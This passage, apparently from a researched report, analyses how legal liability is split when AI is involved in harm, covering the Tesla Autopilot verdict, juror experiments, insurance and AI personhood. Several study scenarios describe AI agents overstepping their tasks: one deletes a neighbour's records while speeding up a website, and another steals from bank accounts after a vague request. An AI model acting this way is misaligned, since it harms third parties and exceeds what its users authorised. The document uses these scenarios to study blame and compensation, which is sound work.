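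Another problem is whether the jury may assign a share of fault to a wrongdoer nobody can find. In another of the study's scenarios, a fan makes fake recordings of an influencer pleading for rescue from kidnappers and posts them on a forum. A scammer plays one to her husband, who sends $100,000, and the police never find the scammer. Suppose a jury would put 80% of the fault on the scammer, 15% on the fan and 5% on the couple. Under several liability, the fan owes $15,000 if the jury may count the scammer's share. If the law lets the jury consider only the parties in court, the fan's share rises to 75% and the couple's to 25%, so he owes $75,000. Defendants therefore gain from blaming an absent party where state law allows it.

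### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was a little over $42 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total usually reported as $243 million. Carrier Management (2026) reported compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, which appears to be the amount after the reduction for McGee's fault.

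Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla doesn't owe McGee's share of about $86 million, which few drivers could pay. McGee had already settled with the family, according to a podcast transcript that Tesla filed with the court, but the transcript doesn't give the amount.

Tesla's 33% share of the fault also matters for the punitive damages, which Florida generally caps at three times the compensatory damages. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the cap applies to the compensatory damages left after the reduction for McGee's fault. Tesla put that amount at $42.3 million, which would cap the punitive damages at about $127 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, and the jury's $200 million punitive award would be under the cap. Tesla's reading would therefore reduce the punitive damages by about $73 million.

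| Outcome for Tesla, in millions | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judgment as it stands | $42.3 | $200.0 | $242.3 |
| Cap applied to Tesla's share | $42.3 | $126.9 | $169.2 |
| Same cap, with the lower damages Tesla proposed | $23.0 | $69.0 | $92.0 |
| Punitive damages no higher than those lower damages | $23.0 | $23.0 | $46.0 |

Tesla mainly argued that it should pay nothing because McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. That admission makes his inattention a but-for cause, but it doesn't rule out a defect as another one. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have limited where Autopilot worked, used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla answered that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented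 the crash.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the cap to Tesla's net share, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warned that manufacturers will abandon new safety features if a reckless driver's misuse can cost them this much. Electrek countered that punitive damages finally make a company pay for overselling such features, and noted that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations over crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The appeal still appears to be pending.

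### What jurors do with the AI's share

The jury in Miami could divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, but jurors who blame the AI itself have to assign that fault to another party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November 2026, tested which party they choose. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four scenarios, all involving a $100,000 loss. Two of the scenarios were the manuscript and the fake kidnapping. In the third, a man with kidney disease ignored an AI system's warning and followed a friend's advice to fast. In the fourth, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to speed up his website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared.

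The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and they divided it again among the other three.
3. The researchers explained how fault becomes money, and participants divided it once more beside a calculator that showed what each defendant could owe.

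Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the comprehension checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. In the manuscript case, three of them first assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Their second answers differed a good deal. The last three columns, which are not from the study, show what the author could collect if the editor had no money.

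| Participant | Author / company / editor | Several liability | Joint and several | Joint and several from 51% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P167 | 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

P167, P099 and P033 initially assigned the same fault to each party, including the AI, but then adjusted the shares differently. P167 moved the AI's whole share to the company. P099 increased everyone's share in proportion. P033 reduced the company's share and increased the two people's shares. Under the 51% rule, the results differ by up to $60,000.

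The study reports two figures for this movement because there are two reasonable baselines. The first assumes the company should absorb all of the AI's fault. By that standard, some of the fault went to the victim or user instead in 71 of 97 records (73%), including those of jurors like P099. The second treats proportional scaling as neutral, and the victim or user received more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 records (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors turned against the people involved. The higher figure is relevant to anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee.

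To test whether jurors would adjust their findings to get the victim paid, the third phase taught some participants a rule with a threshold and others only rules without one. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned about it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 verdicts crossed a threshold that participants had not been told about. Taken together, the four threshold rules made a result on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6), but none had a clear effect by itself.

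Nobody who explained a change mentioned the money, but some of those who crossed the 50% line landed suspiciously close to it. One raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, assuming it had assured the editor that his upload would be safe, which the scenario never mentioned. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

These results are weaker for some rules than for others. In the groups that learned about a threshold, 137 of the 258 verdicts started within the range the researchers defined as close to it, and 8 of those crossed the threshold in the victim's favour. For contributory negligence, only 14 of 58 started in that range. The researchers also didn't tell participants which defendants could pay, although real jurors may well guess that a software company has more money than a freelance editor. The participants all had at least a bachelor's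 degree and didn't deliberate. The paper cites an earlier comparison of real verdicts, in which juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% in states where that would bar recovery. That comparison can't prove that the rule caused the difference, but it is a reason not to assume that real juries ignore thresholds.

### Should careless companies and users share liability?

One paper proposes joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and unintentionally cause a single harm that can't be divided. It notes that Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability but make exceptions for some pollution cases, and that the EU's product liability directive also allows joint and several liability.

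If the editor were broke, the proposal would help the author, who would collect $75,000 instead of $30,000 under P033's verdict. A company that took reasonable care would still owe nothing, and the experiment gives some reassurance that jurors wouldn't invent fault to make it pay. Of 58 verdicts that put the company at zero before participants learned about joint and several liability, two changed, both to 10%. But one of those small changes would expose the company to a $90,000 bill. The participant had blamed only the user at first, then assigned 10% to the victim, 10% to the company and 80% to the user, and gave no reason.

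The rule also works against users. If a start-up that deployed the AI went bankrupt, the victim could collect the whole award from an individual user who was only 5% at fault. The researchers acknowledge the cost to smaller companies but say less about this risk to users. Reallocation would be gentler on users, because a victim who was partly at fault would share the shortfall.

Adding the AI's share of fault to the deployer's would be a better remedy for the misplaced blame itself. Joint and several liability can't restore money the victim loses because jurors raised the victim's own percentage, which was the only shift in 23 of the 97 records. Courts already add an employee's share to the employer's. In a 2021 Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court combined them into 64%, which passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and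 several liability. The same step would turn the 40% and 15% in the manuscript case into 55%, so all three participants would reach P167's result. This remedy would require changing the law in most places, and it would be unfair to a deployer that had no means of testing the model that failed.

### How a careless developer changes the picture

In all four scenarios, the company that deployed the AI had also developed it. The March 2026 study *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* tested a separate question, how judgments change when a developer is added to the scenario. Participants read about an AI system that stole money from bank accounts. In one version the user had only asked it to "generate money quickly", and in another he had ordered the theft. Participants rated how much each party caused the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

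| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vague request | 51 | 80 | – |
| Vague request, developer skipped safety tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Order to steal | 82 | 62 | – |
| Order to steal, developer ignored test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |

Adding the developer lowered the user's rating after the vague request from 51 to 38, and blame fell by a similar amount. The AI's rating did not change significantly. There was no similar drop for the user who had ordered the theft.

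The AI's rating also fell, by about 6 points, and the two declines did not differ significantly, so the contrast between user and AI is uncertain. The developer in the story had also been careless, so the result doesn't show that merely naming a developer helps the user. But the new version added that the user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse.

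One of these ratings could rise without another falling, so they aren't shares of fault like a jury's percentages, which must total 100. If a jury left out the AI and divided fault in proportion to the ratings, adding the developer would cut the user's share from 100% to 32%. Under several liability, that would save the user $68,000 on a $100,000 loss. A user or deployer sued alone therefore has a strong reason to bring the developer into the case.

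Splitting the AI into a language model and a tool had a similar effect, and the user's causal rating after the vague request fell to 25. Shapley shares also change with the number of parties listed, but that change comes from the formula used to calculate them.

### Contracts, indemnities and caps

A verdict determines what the defendants owe the victim, and contracts between the defendants can then shift that cost from one to another. In these contracts, an indemnity is a promise to reimburse another party's losses, and a liability cap limits how much one party can claim from the other.

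Suppose a separate developer had supplied the model in the manuscript case and promised to reimburse the company for claims over leaked text, up to $20,000. The author sues only the company and the editor, and the editor still has no money.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company pays the author | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Developer reimburses | $20,000 | $20,000 |
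| Company's final cost | $10,000 | $70,000 |

A company that agreed to the cap while expecting several liability would risk a large loss if the state adopted the researchers' proposal. It could still claim $60,000 from the editor, but the claim would be worthless.

An indemnity can also run from the customer to the supplier. If a jury assigned 20% of the fault to the developer and 10% to the company, and the company had promised to cover all claims arising from its use of the model, the company would pay the full 30% of the damages. The developer would pay nothing despite having twice the company's fault, so the verdict would give it little reason to change how it trains its models.

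*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* mostly leaves developers and deployers to divide damages by contract, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. That is plausible for its example, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not for a small firm that clicks "accept" on standard terms.

The cap doesn't bind the author, but a customer who agreed to one may be bound by it. If a business pays $1,200 a year for an AI agent under terms that cap liability at a year's fees, and the agent destroys $100,000 worth of its data, its contract claim may be worth only $1,200. Courts often refuse to apply caps to deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, but an ordinary mistake by an agent may be neither. An indemnity is also worth no more than the assets and insurance of whoever gave it.

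Settlements can shift the cost too. If the editor paid the author $10,000 before trial, the company would still owe its own $30,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, some states would subtract the $10,000 from the award, leaving the company owing $80,000. Others would subtract the editor's 60% share, so the company would owe $30,000 and the author would bear the loss from settling for less than that share.

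### When nobody can identify the system

Sometimes the victim can prove that a certain type of product caused the harm but not who made it. In the fake kidnapping, the fan had made one recording with the company's AI and the others with ordinary voice-cloning software. The police knew that the scammer had used one of these recordings, but not which one.

California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours that she attributed to it. Many companies had sold the drug, and after so many years she couldn't tell whose her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would be liable in proportion to its market share unless it proved it couldn't have made the doses her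 mother took. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its sales had caused.

Market-share liability could work for AI if several companies offered the same model with the same flaw. Suppose three companies host identical copies of an open voice-cloning model and handle 50%, 30% and 10% of its use. A victim who lost $100,000 and couldn't trace the recording to a particular host would collect $50,000, $30,000 and $10,000 from the three companies, and would bear the last $10,000 unless the remaining hosts could also be sued.

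Dividing damages by market share fails when the products differ in safety. Suppose company A has 80% of the market and blocks 99% of requests to impersonate people, while company B has 20% and blocks none. If 1,000 such requests arrive in proportion to market share, A lets through 8 and B lets through 200. A would pay 80% of the damages for less than 4% of the harmful recordings. A court could weight the shares by each system's failure rate, but it would need test results that the companies might not have or might not want to disclose.

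Most courts that accept market-share liability have limited it to cases much like the DES cases, where the products were essentially interchangeable. AI systems from different developers usually aren't, and one developer's model can change several times a year. But the approach still gives companies a useful incentive to keep the logs that would identify the right defendant, because a company can escape payment by proving that its system didn't produce the harmful output.

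## Bearing the loss when no party was at fault

The rules for dividing damages help a victim only if somebody is liable. In another version of the trading example, firms A and B each test their agent thoroughly and limit its orders to a size that can't on their own push the token's price below $10. Both agents then react to the same news in the same second. Their combined orders push the price to $9.80, the lender sells the borrower's tokens, and the borrower loses $100,000. Neither firm can see the other's orders, and the exchange has all the safeguards that well-run exchanges use.

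The earlier steps of attribution work here. The exchange's records show what happened, both orders were but-for causes, and the Shapley value gives each firm half. But a negligence claim would fail, because nobody was careless. Customers are in a similar position when they overpay because sellers' agents separately learned to avoid price wars.

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, explains that traditional ethics has trouble with such cases because it usually focuses on what people intended. A and B each meant to sell their own tokens, but it doesn't follow that either of them, or both together, meant to ruin the borrower. If responsibility depends on intention, nobody is responsible for the bad result of these two morally neutral acts.

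### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would make such cases common. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the manual. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something the manual doesn't describe.

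Matthias argues that a machine that learns while in use can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His example is a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer wrote a sound learning program but couldn't predict what it would learn, and a program that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either of them and unrealistic to give up such machines.

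Part of this argument is out of date, because developers now usually fix a language model's internal settings before release and can test the same model that customers will use. But the model's behaviour still depends on its instructions and on the other agents it interacts with, which are hard to predict. Matthias also dismisses statistics too quickly, on the grounds that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best guarantees nothing about a particular lift and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. Statistics can still help to assign costs, because a company that knows how often its lifts fail can save or insure for the failures.

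The responsibility gap differs from the older problem of "many hands", which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. So many people work on a computer system that it may be hard to tell whose mistake caused the harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, find in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that the problem is worse with machine learning. Companies now build products on pre-trained models that many other people worked on, and the people who trained a general-purpose model may have said little about where it was safe to use.

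*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the difference with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had left the doors open, another person had failed to check them, and the designers had put no lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to know how responsible each of them was. Better records can reduce that difficulty, which Cooper and colleagues consider a solvable technical problem. The borrower's records are already complete and show no fault, so improving them wouldn't help.

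Several philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap, including Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. A common argument is that somebody chose to use the system, usually to profit from it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares that person to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and hits a cyclist. The driver had no control at the moment of the crash but knew the risk and drove anyway. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm, but it requires people to foresee only the kind of accident. Trading firms know that prices can fall suddenly, so they would probably count as responsible.

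The comparison works partly because driving with epilepsy may be careless. Few people would want to punish a driver who had gone ten years without a seizure and had a doctor's approval to drive, and the two trading firms are more like that driver.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, separates the question of who is responsible for a harm from the question of whether they deserve blame. In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses a robot to help residents stand up. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders. Porter attributes the harm to the people who delegated the task to the robot, including those who designed and approved it, even if they couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Whether they also deserve blame depends on whether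 they properly weighed the risks, including the moral ones, and had a good enough reason to impose them.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. The argument starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener extends this obligation to everyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against, which with an autonomous lorry could include engineers, testers and users.

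The borrower can therefore reasonably demand an explanation from both firms, but an explanation does not recover the $100,000. Kiener's driver can avoid paying compensation by showing that he took proper care, and so could the firms. Floridi goes further than Kiener and would by default hold every party that contributed to the harm fully responsible, whatever it intended. Two parties can each bear full moral responsibility, but the borrower's loss needs to be compensated only once.

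### The nearest human

If no rule decides who bears a loss, it often falls on the person closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisations behind it, while the human operator bears the harm.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators did make mistakes, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and the instruments they relied on instead were misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

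Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver behind the wheel. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some blame because she had been watching her phone, but Uber had designed a job that required one person to stay alert for hours while a machine did the driving. A company that has an employee approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day creates the same kind of job. The employee's approval might prevent few accidents and still make the employee look responsible for any that happen.

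### Who could bear the loss

| Who bears the loss | Effect on care | Effect on compensation | Effect on useful deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under strict liability | Safer models, but customers have less reason to be careful | Good if the developer is solvent | Careful customers also pay higher prices |
| Deployer, under strict liability | Better settings and fewer risky uses | Poor if the deployer is small | Small firms may stop using agents |
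| Platform operator, under strict liability | Safer rules for everyone on the platform | Good, as the operator is usually easy to find | The platform may shut out unfamiliar agents |
| Whoever could avoid it most cheaply | Best, if the court picks the right party | Slow, and nothing if that party is the victim | Little unnecessary cost |
| Companies' compulsory insurers | Depends on whether premiums reflect risk | Good up to the policy limit | Uses that nobody will insure must stop |
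| A compensation fund | Weak if everyone pays the same levy | Fast, though often with a cap | Predictable costs |
| The victim | Victims protect themselves, if they can | None | Cheap for companies, but people may avoid AI |

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces the economic comparison of strict liability with negligence to Steven Shavell's 1980 work. One of Shavell's main points was that liability affects how much people do as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose an agent causes an average of $10 of harm each time it runs, even with every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, a careful company will run it for a profit of $8 because other people bear the $10 loss. Under strict liability, the company will run it only if it expects to make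 more than $10.

The same rule can discourage useful work if it makes the wrong party pay. A doctor who had to pay for an AI system's mistakes might spend much longer checking each answer, and patients would queue. The 2026 paper points out that economic models of liability rarely include such queues.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose the exchange could prevent most crashes like the borrower's by waiting five minutes before it allows a forced sale, at a cost of $20,000 a year. Firms A and B could prevent them by releasing their orders more slowly, but that would cost them $60,000 each. The exchange should then pay for the losses, although it did nothing wrong, because it would add the delay to avoid paying more in claims.

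This rule requires courts to estimate the cost of precautions that nobody has tried. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later suggested that courts ask an easier question about who can best compare the costs and act on the result. An exchange that sees every order is a good candidate. But sometimes the answer will be the victim. If the borrower could have pledged a few more tokens at almost no cost, Calabresi's rule would leave the borrower with the whole loss.

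A compensation fund can cover a loss without anyone having to decide who could have prevented it. Since 1988 the United States has paid people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. Congress created the fund after lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market. A similar levy on AI agents' transactions could pay the borrower quickly. But if every firm pays the same levy, a firm with a safer agent saves nothing, so the fund would need to charge firms more when their agents are often involved in losses.

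### Why sharing a loss weakens the incentive to prevent it

If the two firms split the borrower's loss, which may seem fair, each gets only half the benefit of its own precautions. In the following example, the exchange can't delay sales, and the figures cover all borrowers over a year. If neither firm releases its orders more slowly, expected losses are $300,000. Each firm that slows its releases spends $60,000 and reduces expected losses by $100,000.

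| Firms that slow their orders | Expected losses | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| One | $200,000 | $60,000 | $260,000 |
| Both | $100,000 | $120,000 | $220,000 |

The best outcome is for both firms to slow down. But if they split the losses equally, slowing down would cost each firm $60,000 and save it only $50,000, so neither would do it. Slowing down is worth the cost only to a firm that bears at least 60% of the losses, and two firms can't both bear 60%.

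Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this problem among people who share what they produce together. The same mathematics applies to a shared loss. Let x and y be the amounts that A and B spend on care, and L the expected loss. The total cost, x + y + L, is lowest when one more dollar of A's care would reduce the loss by exactly a dollar:

−∂L/∂x = 1.

If A bears only a share s of the loss, it stops spending when −s × ∂L/∂x = 1. If s is one half, A stops while another dollar would still prevent $2 of harm. Each party makes the right choice only if it bears the whole loss, which can't be true of both A and B when their shares add up to that loss. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, notes that this short argument covers only rules under which payments change smoothly with the total, and that rules with sudden jumps need a longer proof.

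Firms that share a loss can still have reason to take some care. In the example, each would still take a precaution that cost $40,000. But with ten firms and equal shares, each would skip any precaution that cost more than $10,000, even if it prevented $100,000 of harm.

Holmstrom's result assumes that nobody can observe how much care each party took. If a court can check whether a firm slowed its orders, a negligence rule solves the problem. Suppose a careful firm pays nothing and careless firms pay for all the losses. A can spend $60,000 on care or pay damages of $200,000 if B is careful and $150,000 if B is careless. A will be careful in both cases, and so will B. But borrowers then bear the remaining $100,000 themselves.

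A court could also protect the borrowers by making the firms always pay, and using fault only to decide each firm's share. If both were careful, each would pay half of the remaining losses, so care would cost each firm $110,000 in total. If only one was careless, it would pay $200,000. This seems the best of these rules when there are good records of each firm's precautions.

Without such records, the law can use penalties that add up to more than the loss. If each firm pays the full amount of every loss, one payment can go to the borrower and the other to a public fund. When B is careful, A pays $160,000, including the cost of its precaution, if it is careful too, and $200,000 if it isn't. Being careful also saves A $40,000 when B is careless. Holmstrom likewise found that schemes that don't balance the budget can restore incentives, and saw this as an important role for an outside owner.

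Such penalties can drive useful services out of the market. Suppose each firm earns $150,000 a year from its agent. Their combined $300,000 exceeds the total cost of $220,000, but each firm would owe $160,000 and would rather quit. The fund could prevent this by paying each firm a fixed $50,000 a year. Because the payment wouldn't depend on losses, both firms would still have a reason to be careful, and if they were, the fund would break even on average. Double payment also gives the firms a motive to hide losses or settle them privately with the borrower, and this problem is harder to fix.

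*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies Holmstrom's theory to teams of AI agents. Besides monitoring and penalties, it mentions making one party the residual claimant, which bears whatever gain or loss is left over. An exchange that had to pay every borrower would be a residual claimant. It could then use data it already has to charge higher fees to firms whose agents sell too quickly.

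### What insurers did

Compulsory liability insurance by itself wouldn't help the borrower, because a liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable. Lawmakers would have to combine it with strict liability. The insurance would then compensate victims of firms that can't pay, but it could also make those firms less careful.

*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) models a company whose insurer can't see how much effort it puts into safety. The company compares the cost of that effort with the part of the loss it still has to pay. Suppose a trading firm is liable for all the losses and can spend $60,000 to reduce them by $100,000. If insurance covers half, the firm saves only $50,000 and skips the precaution. To give the firm a reason to take it, the insurer must either cover at most 40% of the losses or inspect the firm and charge it less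 for being careful.

In 2025 some insurers began to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several types of professional and management policy. Other firms began to insure AI risks. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, introduced cover for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began to offer insurance for AI agents that pass an audit against its own safety standard.

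Audits like these address the problem of hidden effort, at least for precautions an auditor can check. But coverage for underperformance might not have helped the trading firms, because both agents did exactly what their owners expected.

Insurers may also face claims from many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, usually between 80 and 120. If all the firms use the same model and a bad update causes every loss, the insurer will receive no claims in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs access to $1 billion to cover a bad year.

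The 2023 paper proposes that governments subsidise premiums at first, when uncertainty about AI makes them too expensive. That would help the market start, but the subsidised premiums would understate the risk that companies create. If governments instead guaranteed only the very largest losses, ordinary premiums would still reflect each company's record.

### Making AI systems answerable

Another proposal would let victims claim against the AI system itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, there may be nobody to sue. The paper compares the agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court doesn't have to believe a ship is conscious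 to do this, and it could similarly seize an agent's money or order somebody to shut down its software.

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that AI should not be held responsible because it lacks the moral understanding that responsibility requires, and that treating it as responsible lets designers and institutions escape responsibility. They still find people's anger at AI informative. For example, when patients or staff complain that they couldn't change a system's decision, the organisation has probably left people too little control.

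Leibo and colleagues can answer the first objection, because seizing an agent's money compensates the victim whether or not the agent understands why. The second objection is more serious, because a ship is worth a lot of money, whereas a copy of an agent may be worth almost nothing. If firm A could make its trading agent a separate legal person with $1,000 in its account, the borrower might win a $100,000 judgment and collect only $1,000. Lawmakers could require each agent to hold enough capital or insurance, but they could impose the same requirement on firm A without making its agent a person. The proposal makes more sense for agents whose owners have died or can't be traced, because the agent's own funds may be all that a victim can recover.
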